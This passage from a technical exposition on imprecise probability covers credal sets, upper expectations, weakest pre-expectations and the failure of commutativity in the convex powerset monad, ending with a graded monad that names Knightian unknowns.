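| x ⊕ ★ = x | 0 to 0.99 | 0.01 to 1 |
| x ⊕ ★ = x and x +ₚ ★ = ★ | No behaviours | No behaviours |

Without extra equations, ★ is an ordinary outcome, and an uncertain value is a convex set of distributions on the plain values and ★. Of the three versions, only this one lets a modeller check a requirement such as "the robot gets stuck at most 2% of the time".

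The *bottom* equation x ⊕ ★ = x treats stopping as an option that is always available. The set for x must then contain every mixture of x and ★, and more generally, one can move probability from other outcomes to ★. Upper bounds on the probability of a crash stay the same, because stopping early never makes a crash more likely, but the lower bound on any desired outcome becomes 0. Mio and colleagues describe one process that either performs an action three times or stops immediately, and another that always performs it at least twice. The bottom equation makes them equal. Treating them as equal may be acceptable if the action is dangerous, but not if a customer is waiting for it.

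The *black-hole* equation x +ₚ ★ = ★ means that any chance of stopping removes all other behaviour. Here ★ is the empty set, and the equation restates the problem that a weighted Minkowski sum with an empty set is always empty. The equation matches *convex Segala systems*, a widely used model in which a state may have no next step. It also rules out a useful distance between systems, because x +ₚ ★ should approach x as p approaches 1 but always equals ★.

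The more cautious *top* equation, x ⊕ ★ = ★, treats a choice that may lead to stopping as stopping. This suits someone who has to prove that a system never gets stuck. Mio and colleagues leave it for future work, though their preliminary results suggest that combining it with the black-hole equation gives a monad.

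## Computing worst cases with upper expectations

Rewriting a model into its standard form gives the whole credal set, which is usually far more than a verifier needs. An even mixture of ten binary choices can have 1,024 extreme points, but a requirement such as "the expected repair bill is at most £50" depends only on the largest expected bill. Most algorithms therefore work with a function that takes a cost and returns its worst expected value, without ever building the set. For finitely many outcomes, this function contains the same information as the credal set and is much easier to compose.

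### Upper and lower expectations

Let f assign a number, such as a cost, to every outcome. Under a distribution p, its expected value is E_p(f) = Σₓ p(x) · f(x). For a credal set S, the *upper expectation* U_S(f) is the largest value of E_p(f) over all p in S, and the *lower expectation* L_S(f) is the smallest. Upper and lower probabilities are the special case in which f is 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise. Either function determines the other, because L_S(f) = −U_S(−f). For example, the smallest expected profit is minus the largest expected loss.

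If a program stores S as a list of vertices, it can compute f's expected value at each vertex and take the largest. If S comes from linear constraints, finding the maximum is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently, as Škulj (2025) notes in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains*. Suppose a late parcel costs £10 and a lost one £60. The chance of losing it is at most 0.05, and the chance that it is late or lost is at most 0.3. Losing the parcel costs more, so the worst case assigns probability 0.05 to "lost" and the remaining 0.25 to "late", and the upper expectation is 0.05 × 60 + 0.25 × 10 = £5.50.

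Every upper expectation U satisfies four laws, for all functions f and g, all numbers c and all a ≥ 0:

- It is *monotone*: if f(x) ≤ g(x) for every outcome x, then U(f) ≤ U(g).
- It is *subadditive*: U(f + g) ≤ U(f) + U(g).
- It is *positively homogeneous*: U(a·f) = a·U(f).
- It is *additive in constants*: U(f + c) = U(f) + c.

Subadditivity is an inequality because the left side must use the same distribution for f and g, while the right side can use a different worst case for each. This is why adding the upper probabilities of green and blue in Ellsberg's urn gave a loose bound. Lower expectations satisfy the same laws, except that the inequality for sums is reversed.

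### Why the function determines the set

The four laws describe upper expectations completely. If there are finitely many outcomes, every function U that satisfies them is the upper expectation of exactly one credal set, namely

S_U = { p : E_p(f) ≤ U(f) for every f }.

Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, credits Peter Huber's 1981 book with the result that some set of distributions exists for every such U. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) states the version for lower expectations as the Lower Envelope Theorem. The proof below uses the separating hyperplane theorem. By this theorem, if a point lies outside a convex set, some hyperplane has the point on one side and the set on the other, though either may touch it. If the set is closed, the hyperplane can be chosen to leave a gap on both sides.

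Two different credal sets can't have the same upper expectation, because a credal set S can be recovered from its upper expectation U_S. S is the set of distributions p with E_p(f) ≤ U_S(f) for every cost function f. Every distribution in S satisfies these inequalities by the definition of U_S. If q is outside S, a hyperplane strictly separates q from S, since S is closed and convex. This gives a cost function f with E_q(f) > U_S(f), so q violates one of the inequalities.

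The harder part is to show that every U satisfying the laws comes from a credal set. Given any function f₀, we need a distribution p in S_U with E_p(f₀) = U(f₀). We can assume that U(f₀) = 0, because we can subtract the constant U(f₀) from f₀.

1. Let N be the set of all functions g with U(g) < 0. By subadditivity and homogeneity, N is convex, and it contains every positive multiple of its members. It does not contain f₀.
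2. A hyperplane therefore separates f₀ from N. This means that there are weights w(x), not all zero, such that w(g) ≤ w(f₀) for every g in N, where w(g) stands for Σₓ w(x) · g(x).
3. If g is in N, so is t·g for every t > 0, and so t·w(g) ≤ w(f₀). Letting t grow shows that w(g) ≤ 0. Letting it shrink to 0 shows that w(f₀) ≥ 0.
4. No weight is negative. For any outcome x and any t > 0, take the function that is −1 − t at x and −1 elsewhere. By monotonicity its upper expectation is at most −1, so it is in N. If w(x) were negative, a large enough t would make the weighted sum positive, which line 3 forbids. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into a distribution p.
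5. For any function h and any ε > 0, additivity in constants gives h − U(h) − ε an upper expectation of −ε, so this function is in N. By line 3, E_p(h) ≤ U(h) + ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, E_p(h) ≤ U(h), and p is in S_U.
6. Line 3 gives E_p(f₀) ≥ 0 and line 5 gives E_p(f₀) ≤ 0, so E_p(f₀) = 0 = U(f₀).

Without monotonicity some weights could be negative, and without additivity in constants they might not add up to 1.

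The correspondence also respects refinement: S is contained in T exactly when U_S(f) ≤ U_T(f) for every f.

### Working backwards

The operations on credal sets become simple arithmetic on upper expectations. For a nondeterministic choice between S and T, the upper expectation of f is the larger of U_S(f) and U_T(f). For a coin flip between S and T, it is the weighted average of the two values. The equations of a convex semilattice then become facts about maxima and averages. Distributivity, for instance, means that averaging x with the larger of y and z gives the same result as averaging x with each and taking the larger.

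The order of averaging and maximizing matters. In the matching game, if the adversary sees the coin before naming a side, we average the maxima for the two sides of the coin, and the largest chance of a match is 1. If it names a side first, we take the maximum of the averages, and the chance is ½.

For steps in sequence, let S be the credal set for the first step, let g(x) be the credal set for the second step after outcome x, and let h be a cost on the final outcomes. Then

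U_{S >>= g}(h) = U_S(x ↦ U_{g(x)}(h)).

In words, first find the worst expected cost from each possible result of the first step, and then treat these numbers as the costs of the first step. To prove this, recall that bind picks a distribution p from S and a distribution qₓ from each g(x). The left side is therefore the largest value of

Σₓ p(x) · E_{qₓ}(h).

The probabilities p(x) are not negative, so for any p, the sum is largest when each qₓ gives h its largest expected value, U_{g(x)}(h). We can therefore maximize over the second step before the first. Maximizing over p then gives the right side.

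Proving associativity for CP required an averaging argument. Goubault-Larrecq points out that for functions like U, the monad laws hold just as they do for the *continuation monad*, whose values are functions that take the rest of the computation as input. Both ways of grouping three steps produce the same nested expression, so this proof needs no averaging.

The robot tries twice to move forward, with a chance of success between 0.6 and 0.9 each time. Ending in the middle of the road costs £100, ending on the near side costs £10 for the delay, and crossing costs nothing.

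| Position after the first move | Worst chance that the second move succeeds | Highest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Near side | 0.9 | 0.9 × £100 + 0.1 × £10 = £91 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.4 × £100 = £40 |

If the first move succeeds with probability p, the expected cost is 40p + 91(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.6, so the upper expectation is £60.40. Taking minima instead gives £64 and £10 for the two positions and a lower expectation of £15.40. Neither calculation needs the six vertices of the robot's credal set. However, the same credal set can be used to answer questions about any cost, whereas each new cost requires another backward pass.

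The method assumes that the unknown for each position can vary independently of the others. Škulj calls this "separately specified rows", after the rows of a transition matrix, and describes it as a key requirement for computation. For the robot on loose gravel, working backwards gives an upper bound of 0.77 when the chance of success may depend on everything that has happened so far. If the chance depends only on the move, the true maximum is 0.62, so the bound of 0.77 still holds but is not tight.

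When a process repeats the same uncertain step, one can repeat the same substitution. Planners call this robust value iteration. Suppose a working machine breaks down each day with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and engineers repair a broken one each day with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. The table gives the largest probability that the machine is broken after a given number of days.

| Days ahead | Working today | Broken today |
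|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.8 × 0.200 + 0.2 × 0.500 = 0.260 | 0.5 × 0.200 + 0.5 × 0.500 = 0.350 |
| 3 | 0.278 | 0.305 |
| Long run | 0.286 | 0.286 |

*Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (Caprio, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several conditions under which the starting state of an imprecise Markov chain soon stops mattering. One of these, from Gert de Cooman and colleagues (2009), guarantees convergence to a single credal set from any starting set.

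### Weakest pre-expectations

Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan use the same backward calculation to verify programs. Their method extends Edsger Dijkstra's *weakest preconditions*, which work backwards from a yes-or-no requirement on a program's result to the starting states that guarantee it. McIver and Morgan replace yes and no with numbers. In their vocabulary, an "expectation" is a function from program states to non-negative numbers, like f above, and not its average. The *weakest pre-expectation* of f for a program C, written wp(C, f), gives the guaranteed expected value of f after running C from each starting state. The rules for programs without loops, as in *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (2026), are short:

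| Program | Weakest pre-expectation of f |
|---|---|
| Set the variable x to e | f with e in place of x |
| Run C₁ and then C₂ | wp(C₁, wp(C₂, f)) |
| Run C₁ with probability p, otherwise C₂ | p · wp(C₁, f) + (1 − p) · wp(C₂, f) |
| Run C₁ or C₂, chosen nondeterministically | the smaller of wp(C₁, f) and wp(C₂, f) in each state |

Consider a program that adds 2 to x with probability ½, after which a scheduler either doubles x or adds 3 to it. We want the smallest expected final value of x. The last step turns x into min(2x, x + 3), and the coin flip turns this into

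½ · min(2x + 4, x + 5) + ½ · min(2x, x + 3).

This formula covers every starting value. If x starts at 2, the result is ½ × 7 + ½ × 4 = 5.5. A scheduler that always doubles, or always adds 3, can't get below 6. The rules assume that the scheduler can see x and choose between doubling and adding 3 accordingly.

A loop requires a least fixed point, because its pre-expectation appears on both sides of its own equation.

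The rule for nondeterministic choice takes a minimum because McIver and Morgan's f usually measures something good, and the minimum bounds it from below. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the *angelic* version, which *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (2023) studies alongside the demonic one. The names can mislead a verifier, because the angelic version gives the worst case when f measures something bad. For example, if f is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the angelic calculation gives an upper bound on the chance of a crash. The demonic one gives the smallest chance of a crash, which guarantees nothing about safety.

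*Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) proves that the angelic value, a supremum over schedulers, is the same whether schedulers can remember the past or must choose by the current program state alone. For a two-step process, this holds because the best qₓ depends only on x, as the proof of the backward rule shows. *Quantifier Elimination and Craig Interpolation, Quantitatively* (2025) extends the rules to choices with infinitely many options, such as setting a variable to any number. For programs without loops that use only linear arithmetic, its method still produces an explicit formula for the smallest or largest expected outcome.

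### Bounds on events are not enough

It is tempting to store only the upper and lower probability of each event, since most requirements concern events. This loses information. Consider two credal sets on three outcomes, each the convex hull of three distributions:

- A is the hull of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5).
- B is the hull of (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

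In both sets, the probability of each single outcome ranges from 0.2 to 0.5, and that of each pair of outcomes from 0.5 to 0.8. The two sets therefore have the same probability bounds for every event, but they give different upper expectations for the payoff (1, 0.5, 0). Its expected values are 0.65, 0.45 and 0.40 at the vertices of A, and 0.60, 0.55 and 0.35 at those of B, so its upper expectation is 0.65 in A and 0.60 in B.

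If we keep only the event bounds, we have to allow every distribution that satisfies them. These distributions form a hexagon whose vertices are the six distributions above, and the expected payoff over the hexagon ranges from 0.35 to 0.65. These two values are sound bounds for both A and B, but the upper bound is loose for B and the lower bound is loose for A.

The difference matters even if the final requirement concerns only an event. Suppose the three outcomes are a component's possible states after its first step, and the second step fails with probability 1, 0.5 and 0 from these states. The upper probability that the whole system fails is then 0.65 for A and 0.60 for B. If this upper probability must be at most 0.62, B passes, but an engineer who recorded only event probabilities after the first step can't prove it.

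Halpern gives an example with a bag of 100 marbles that are red, blue or yellow. In one version, at most 50 are blue and at most 50 are yellow. In the other, there are equally many blue and yellow marbles. Every event has the same bounds in both versions. Now consider a bet that wins $1 on blue and loses $1 on yellow. Its expected value is exactly 0 in the second version but can be anything from −$0.50 to $0.50 in the first. (Halpern gives −$1 to $1, but no more than half the marbles can be blue, or yellow.)

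Event bounds also obey more complicated laws than expectations do. Halpern quotes a condition by Bernd Anger and Jörn Lembcke that characterises lower probabilities completely. If a list of events covers every outcome in an event V exactly m + n times and every other outcome exactly m times, then the lower probabilities of the listed events must add up to at most m + n·p, where p is the lower probability of V. With expectations, this follows in one line, because the functions for the listed events add up to m + n·v, where v is 1 on V and 0 elsewhere, and the reversed inequality for sums gives the bound m + n·L(v).

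### Prices, preferences, risks and programs

Several fields arrived at these functions separately, and each gives them a different use.

Peter Walley's theory of *coherent previsions* (1991) starts from prices. According to *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes* (2020), the upper prevision of a gamble is the infimum of the prices at which someone would sell it. The lower prevision is the supremum of the prices at which they would buy it, so the theory uses both the maximum and the minimum. The laws prevent a sure loss. Suppose someone sells two tickets, one for 30p that pays £1 if the next ball is green, and one for 60p that pays £1 if it isn't. They collect 90p and pay out £1 whatever happens. Subadditivity rules out these prices because the two tickets together are worth exactly £1.

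A modeller can use Walley's theory without believing that any distribution in the set is the true one. The theory also lets the modeller start from incomplete information, such as a few price limits. Their *natural extension* is the tightest set of limits they imply for all other gambles, and *Errors bounds for finite approximations of coherent lower previsions* (2016) identifies it with the lower expectation of a credal set. The £5.50 bound for the parcel is an example, stated as an upper limit and derived from two limits on events.

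In economics, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed *maxmin expected utility* in 1989. A person who follows this rule chooses the option with the largest lower expected utility, which is the minimum over the credal set. In Ellsberg's urn, most people would rather bet on red than on green, but would also rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". The rule predicts both preferences, because the lower probabilities are 1/3 and 0 for the first pair of bets, and 2/3 and 1/3 for the second. Gilboa and Schmeidler also give postulates about preferences that lead to this rule, as Savage had done for ordinary expected utility. Halpern thinks it debatable whether their postulates describe rationality any better than Savage's, but says that they undercut the claim that Savage's define rationality.

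Maxmin ranks options by their worst cases, which isn't always what an engineer wants when comparing two designs. In an example from Halpern, one option has expected utility 2 under one distribution and 4 under another, while a second has 1 and 3. The ranges overlap, but the first option is better by 1 under both distributions. An engineer can detect this by computing the lower expectation of the difference between the options, which is 1 here, instead of subtracting one range from the other.

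Banks and their regulators must decide how much capital to hold against a risky position. In 1999, Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed *coherent risk measures* for this purpose. These are upper expectations of the loss, so each is the maximum expected loss over a credal set. Subadditivity here means that two merged positions never require more capital than they would separately. One coherent risk measure, *expected shortfall*, uses a credal set built from a single estimated distribution. Expected shortfall at 20% is the average loss in the worst fifth of cases. It equals the upper expectation over all distributions that make no outcome more than five times as likely as the estimate does. If a position loses £100 with an estimated probability of 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing, the worst of these distributions raises the probability to 0.5, and the expected shortfall is £50.

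For programs, Goubault-Larrecq's *previsions* make these functions into monads. Superlinear previsions take the minimum and describe demonic choice, sublinear previsions take the maximum and describe angelic choice, and *forks* are compatible pairs of one of each. He proves that, on suitable topological spaces, weak distributive laws produce these monads for the corresponding kinds of nondeterminism, so the weak law that leads to convex sets also leads to backward calculation.

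Keimel and Plotkin (2016), in *Mixed powerdomains for probability and nondeterminism*, likewise treat all three cases, in a domain-theoretic setting that allows for programs that never finish. Their terms can be confusing: the "lower" version takes the supremum, and the "upper" version the infimum. Because their costs can't be negative, the rule L(f) = −U(−f) is not available, and neither bound determines the other. A pair of bounds must therefore also satisfy

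L(f + g) ≤ L(f) + U(g) ≤ U(f + g),

which follows from the other laws when costs can be negative.

Keimel and Plotkin also extend the duality from single credal sets to program steps. A forward description of a step assigns a set of distributions to each starting state, and a backward description turns each cost on the results into a cost on the starting states. They prove that the two descriptions are equivalent when the backward one is "healthy", meaning that it satisfies the appropriate laws. An engineer can therefore specify a component by its worst-case costs alone, then check the laws to confirm that some combination of chance and nondeterminism has exactly those costs.

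## Placing components side by side

Credal sets and upper expectations both handle steps in sequence, but parallel composition is harder. If a plant has two pumps, an engineer needs one credal set for the pair, yet CP can give different sets depending on which pump the model runs first.

### When a wiring diagram has one meaning

Suppose a diagram has a box t that outputs x and a box u that outputs y, and both outputs feed into a third box, v. The diagram does not specify whether t or u runs first, so it has a single meaning only if the order makes no difference.

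Write x ← t; u for "run t, call the result x, and continue with u". Liell-Cock and Staton ask for two equations:

- *Commutativity*: (x ← t; y ← u; v) = (y ← u; x ← t; v), if u doesn't use x and t doesn't use y.
- *Discardability*: (x ← t; u) = u, if u doesn't use x.

According to *From Gs-monoidal to Oplax Cartesian Categories* (2022), the uncertain processes of a monad inherit parallel composition from the plain functions exactly when the monad is commutative. Fritz proves that if the monad is also discardable, the processes form a Markov category.

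A monad can have either property without the other. The powerset monad with the empty set included is commutative but not discardable, because a step with no possible results leaves the whole program with no results, even if nothing uses that step's output. CP is discardable, since mixing a convex set with itself gives the same set, but it isn't commutative.

### A fair coin and an unknown bit

Let c be the result of a fair coin flip and k a bit from a Knightian choice. Neither step uses the other's result, and the program returns the pair (c, k).

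Suppose the coin comes first. CP's bind then picks a distribution for k separately for each side of the coin. If k is 1 with probability α after heads and β after tails, the pair has this distribution:

| | k = 1 | k = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | α/2 | (1 − α)/2 |
| Tails | β/2 | (1 − β)/2 |

Since α and β can each be anything from 0 to 1, the credal set is a square containing every joint distribution in which the coin is fair.

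If the choice comes first, k is 1 with some probability γ, and the coin is fair whatever k is. Then α = β = γ, so c and k are independent, and only a diagonal of the square remains. The diagonal describes the matching game when the adversary names a side first, and the full square describes it when the adversary has seen the coin.

A modeller can get the right answer for this pair by writing the choice before the coin, but that doesn't work in general. Suppose two people sit in sealed rooms. Each sees a fair coin land in their own room, then guesses how the coin in the other room lands. Each is right with probability ½. To model this in CP, the first coin must come before the first person's guess, which must come before the second coin because the first person can't see it. Likewise, the second coin must come before the second person's guess, which must come before the first coin. No order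 satisfies all four requirements. If a guess comes after the coin it is about, CP allows that person to be right every time. If both guesses come before the coins they are about, at least one person must guess before their own coin lands, and the chance that both are right in CP is exactly ¼. That is unsound, because if each person names the side they saw, both are right whenever the coins match, which happens with probability ½.

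### Two programs with three outcomes

Liell-Cock and Staton show the problem with two programs that return r, g or b. The first makes one Knightian choice, x, between true and false. The second makes two, x and y. Each program then flips a fair coin, z, and the result decides which branch it follows:

| Branch | First program: one shared unknown | Second program: two separate unknowns |
|---|---|---|
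| Then-branch (z is true) | r if x is true, otherwise g | r if x is true, otherwise g |
| Else-branch (z is false) | r if x is true, otherwise b | r if y is true, otherwise b |

For example, a courier flips a coin to choose between a northern and a southern road. The outcome is r if the chosen road is closed and the courier turns back, g if the courier gets through on the northern road, and b if the courier gets through on the southern road. In the first program, a single storm closes both roads or neither. In the second, each road has its own gate, and nobody knows which gates are shut.

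If x is true in the first program, the result is r. If x is false, it is g or b with probability ½ each. The credal set is the segment from r to ½g + ½b. The second program has four combinations of x and y, and each gives an extreme point:

| x | y | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | r |
| True | False | ½r + ½b |
| False | True | ½r + ½g |
| False | False | ½g + ½b |

These are the corners of a parallelogram, and the first program's segment is one of its diagonals. Suppose turning back costs £50, the northern road has a £100 toll and the southern road is free. The expected cost is exactly £50 with one storm, but can be anything from £25 to £75 with two gates.

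### A proof that the two programs are equal

The two programs describe different situations, yet Liell-Cock and Staton derive one from the other using commutativity, discardability and a standard rule about if-then-else, called *hoisting*. If both branches start with the same step, and the test doesn't use that step's result, hoisting moves the step in front of the test. The last column below gives each program's credal set in CP.

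| | Program | Reason it equals the one before | Set in CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw x, flip z, then branch; both branches use x | | Segment |
| 2 | Flip z, draw x, then branch; both branches use x | Commutativity | Quadrilateral |
| 3 | Flip z, then branch; each branch draws its own x | Hoisting, in reverse | Quadrilateral |
| 4 | The same, but the else-branch calls its draw y | Renaming a variable | Quadrilateral |
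| 5 | The same, but each branch draws both x and y and ignores one | Discardability | Quadrilateral |
| 6 | Flip z, draw x and y, then branch | Hoisting | Quadrilateral |
| 7 | Draw x and y, flip z, then branch | Commutativity | Quadrilateral |

CP fails the first equality, between programs 1 and 2. When the coin comes first, CP's bind allows one distribution for x after heads and another after tails, so a single storm behaves like two separate gates. The last equality also uses commutativity, but that step holds in CP because each side of the coin uses a different bit, so a chooser who sees the coin gains nothing. A modeller who tested only programs 6 and 7 would wrongly conclude that commutativity holds in CP.

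The derivation shows that any model that obeys all the rules must give the two programs the same meaning, and so can't represent the difference between the storm and the gates. Liell-Cock and Staton trace the paradox to program 3, where the two draws of x could come from one urn or from two. Their solution gives each unknown a name, which specifies whether the draws come from the same urn.

One could instead give up hoisting, as Liell-Cock and Staton do in a model that keeps commutativity. Their model treats two components as equal if a single relabelling of their unknowns turns the first into the second for every input. For example, "r if x, otherwise b" equals "b if x, otherwise r", because swapping true and false makes no difference to a completely unknown bit. But replacing a branch with an "equal" one can change the program. In the else-branch of program 1, whose other branch also uses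 x, the first component gives the segment from r to ½g + ½b, while the second gives the segment from ½r + ½b to ½r + ½g, the other diagonal of the quadrilateral. The model may still suit languages that have no general if-then-else.

Replacing CP with another monad on ordinary sets won't help either. On the Category Theory Zulip, an online forum, Staton said that no commutative, discardable monad on sets can contain both the finite powerset monad and the distribution monad. Such a monad would cause the collapse that makes every nondeterministic choice equal to a fair coin flip.

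### A published claim to the contrary

In 2008, Bart Jacobs published a lemma (Lemma 5.2 of his paper on trace semantics for systems with both kinds of choice) stating that a monad of convex sets is commutative. Liell-Cock and Staton note that their programs contradict it. A short calculation in nLab's *convex powerset of distributions monad*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of category theory, also shows that CP isn't commutative. In the notation used here, it compares

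(r +½ b) ⊕ (g +½ r) with (r ⊕ g) +½ (b ⊕ r).

The left side is the second diagonal, on which r always has probability ½. The right side is the whole quadrilateral, where r can have any probability.

Plummer and Cîrstea (2025), in *Traces via Strategies in Two-Player Games*, found the mistake independently. In their main example, which has no probabilities, a controller picks x₁ or x₂ and an environment picks y₁ or y₂. If the controller moves first, it can ensure that the result contains x₁, or that it contains x₂. If the environment moves first, the controller can also ensure that the two indices match, or that they differ. Plummer and Cîrstea add that the same counterexample works for convex sets of distributions.

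The mistake affects proofs that rely on the lemma. Plummer and Cîrstea wanted to describe the possible observations of a system, step by step. If the monad were commutative, a general theorem would have covered systems that split into several parts at once, because commutativity provides a way to combine the parts' uncertain results. Since it isn't, they restricted their work to systems that either stop or move to a single next state. These systems don't need commutativity because they never pair two uncertain results.

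### Choosing a joint model

An engineer with credal sets S and T for two components still needs a credal set for the pair. The candidates Lynch mentions differ in how one component's result may depend on the other's, and none of them meets all the conditions for a Markov category.

The **independent products** model contains p × q for every p in S and q in T, where p × q multiplies the probabilities. These products usually don't form a convex set, so CP requires their convex hull. The model suits components with separate causes, such as pumps from different factories on different power supplies, if neither reacts to the other. It also gives the right answer for the sealed rooms, where CP's bind fails in every order.

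In a **one-sided product**, the second component may react to the first. The model contains every joint distribution p(x) · qₓ(y) with p in S and each qₓ in T, so the second component's distribution can change with x but must stay in T. This suits a backup pump whose operator has watched the main pump and adjusts the backup's settings within known limits. CP produces this model when it runs the first component and then the second.

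One way to combine the components is to include every joint distribution whose marginals lie in S and T respectively. The *marginals* of a joint distribution are the distributions it gives to each component alone. This model suits components that may share a cause, such as pumps on the same power line, when the strength of the link is unknown.

Suppose pump A fails with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and pump B with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3.

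| Joint model | Symmetric? | Associative? | Sound if the dependence is unknown? | Both pumps fail | Exactly one fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull of independent products | Yes | Yes | No | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.18 to 0.38 |
| One-sided, B reacts to A | No | Yes | No | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.16 to 0.42 |
| One-sided, A reacts to B | No | Yes | No | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.17 to 0.41 |
| All joints with the given marginals | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.50 |

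Associativity means that three components give the same set whichever two the engineer pairs first. For the hull of products, either grouping gives the hull of all triple products. For all joints, either grouping gives every joint distribution whose three marginals lie in their respective sets. With one-sided products, either grouping lets the second component react to the first, and the third to both. The order of the components does matter for one-sided products, as the different ranges for "exactly one fails" show.

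The hull of products lies inside each one-sided set, and both one-sided sets lie inside the set of all joint distributions. If the dependence is unknown, only the set of all joint distributions is safe. Suppose both pumps fail exactly when the power is cut, which happens with probability 0.2. Each pump then fails with probability 0.2, which is within its range, but both fail together with probability 0.2, more than three times the bound of 0.06. The one-sided products exclude this case because they cap B's chance of failure at 0.3 even after A has failed, whereas here it rises to 1. Intersecting the two one-sided sets would restore symmetry, but the bound would still be at most 0.06.

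For two completely unknown bits, all the models contain every joint distribution. For two components with precisely known distributions p and q, the hull of products and both one-sided models contain only p × q. The order of sequencing therefore makes no difference when both components are purely nondeterministic or both are purely probabilistic, but it can matter when one is nondeterministic and the other is probabilistic, as with the coin and the unknown bit.

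Even in the two symmetric models, redrawing a wiring diagram can change the result. Under the hull of products, if the modeller draws the fair coin and the unknown bit level with each other, the result is the diagonal, with c and k independent. If the modeller moves the unknown bit slightly later, the diagram becomes two steps in sequence, and CP's bind gives the whole square.

If components placed side by side can have any joint distribution with the given marginals, the result can depend on how the diagram is drawn, even for two fair coins. When the coins are drawn level with each other, they may be linked in any way, so the probability that they match can be anything from 0 to 1. When the second coin is drawn later, the first result is already fixed by the time the second coin lands. A fair coin paired with a fixed value still lands evenly, so averaging over the first result gives two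 independent flips, which match with probability exactly ½. If a hidden mechanism links the coins, only the first drawing is sound.

An engineer who allows all joint distributions because the dependence between components is unknown should therefore work out the credal set for each component's entire run, and only then pair the components. This isn't possible if the components exchange signals during the run, because their runs can't then be analysed separately.

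## Naming the unknowns

When the coin comes first, CP can't distinguish one storm from two gates, because a credal set lists the possible distributions without recording which unknowns they depend on. Liell-Cock and Staton track these unknowns by giving every Knightian choice a name. If both branches of the courier's program call knight(a₁), they get the same bit, as with the storm. If one calls knight(a₁) and the other knight(a₂), they get separate bits, as with the gates.

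### Distributions that depend on an assignment

Let A be a finite set of names. A *truth assignment* on A makes each name true or false, so k names have 2ᵏ assignments, and 2^A stands for the set of all of them. A computation that uses the names in A and returns a value in X is a function

t : 2^A → D(X).

Once the assignment is fixed, the only remaining uncertainty is probabilistic, so t returns an ordinary distribution. A fair coin flip uses no names. The computation knight(a) uses one name and returns the value of a with probability 1.

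Since nobody knows the assignment, the credal set of t allows every distribution on assignments:

⟦t⟧ = { p >>= t : p in D(2^A) }.

This set is the convex hull of the distributions t(α) for all assignments α. A worst-case expectation is therefore the largest of at most 2ᵏ ordinary expectations. The distribution p can also correlate the names, for example so that either both gates are shut or neither is.

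Suppose a second step f uses a separate set of names, B. For an assignment α on A and an assignment β on B, sequencing gives

(t >>= f)(α, β)(y) = Σₓ t(α)(x) · f(x)(β)(y).

Every x in the sum has the same β, whereas in CP the chooser could pick a different distribution for the second step after each x.

Pairing two computations t and u gives (x, y) the probability t(α)(x) · u(β)(y). Running u first gives the same product, so the order of the steps doesn't matter. If nothing uses x, summing over x leaves u(β), because the probabilities t(α)(x) add up to 1, so one can delete an unused step. For two pumps with separate names, the credal set is the hull of independent products, but redrawing the diagram no longer changes the answer. A fair coin and an unknown bit stay independent whether the modeller draws them level with each other or one after the other.

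These rules define a *graded monad*, a monad whose computations carry labels that are combined when the computations are combined. Here the label is the set of names a computation uses. The unit uses no names, and bind takes the disjoint union of the sets. The construction combines D with the reader monad, which the no-go theorems didn't cover. The reader monad lets programs look up a stored setting, which here is the assignment.

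The names have to be disjoint because a repeated name would be ambiguous. Suppose a program runs y ← knight(a) and then z ← knight(a). Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, point out that the second line could refer to the ball already drawn or to another ball from the same urn. In the first case, z always equals y. In the second, if a proportion p of the balls are marked "true", the two draws match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which can be as low as ½. A program that needs the first ball again can reuse the variable y. The two branches of an if-then-else can share a name because only one runs.

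### Two columns or four

A computation with finitely many outcomes is a matrix with one column for each assignment and one row for each outcome. Each column is a probability distribution. The graded Markov category *ImP* (for "imprecise probability") consists of these matrices, extended to steps that take an input:

- The types are finite sets.
- A *grade* γ is also a finite set. It may be 2^A, but an unknown with three options can have a grade with three elements.
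- A step from X to Y with grade γ is a matrix with one column for each pair of an element of γ and an element of X, and one row for each element of Y.

A precise choice among n options is a single column of probabilities, while a Knightian choice is the n × n identity matrix, since each element of the grade leads to one option with certainty.

In the courier's program with one shared name, the then-branch has the columns r and g, and the else-branch has the columns r and b. The fair coin averages the two matrices column by column:

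| Shared name | a₁ true | a₁ false |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 0 |
| g | 0 | ½ |
| b | 0 | ½ |

With separate names, both branches first need four columns. The then-branch ignores a₂ and the else-branch ignores a₁, so some of their columns repeat:

| Separate names | Both true | Only a₁ true | Only a₂ true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Then-branch | r | r | g | g |
| Else-branch | r | b | r | b |
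| Probability of r | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Probability of g | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Probability of b | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |

The matrices give the correct expected costs, exactly £50 for the storm and £25 to £75 for the gates, whether the program draws the unknowns before or after the coin.

ImP can also describe the two people in sealed rooms, which CP couldn't do with any order of steps. Each person sees the coin in their own room, so each guess needs two names, one for each side the coin may show. There are 16 ways to assign values to the four names, and each gives a column that fixes a guessing rule for each person. In every column, each person is right with probability ½. Both are right with probability ½ if each names the side they saw, and never if one names the side they saw and the other names the opposite side. The chance that both are right therefore lies between 0 and ½, and both bounds are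 tight.

### Changing names without changing the credal set

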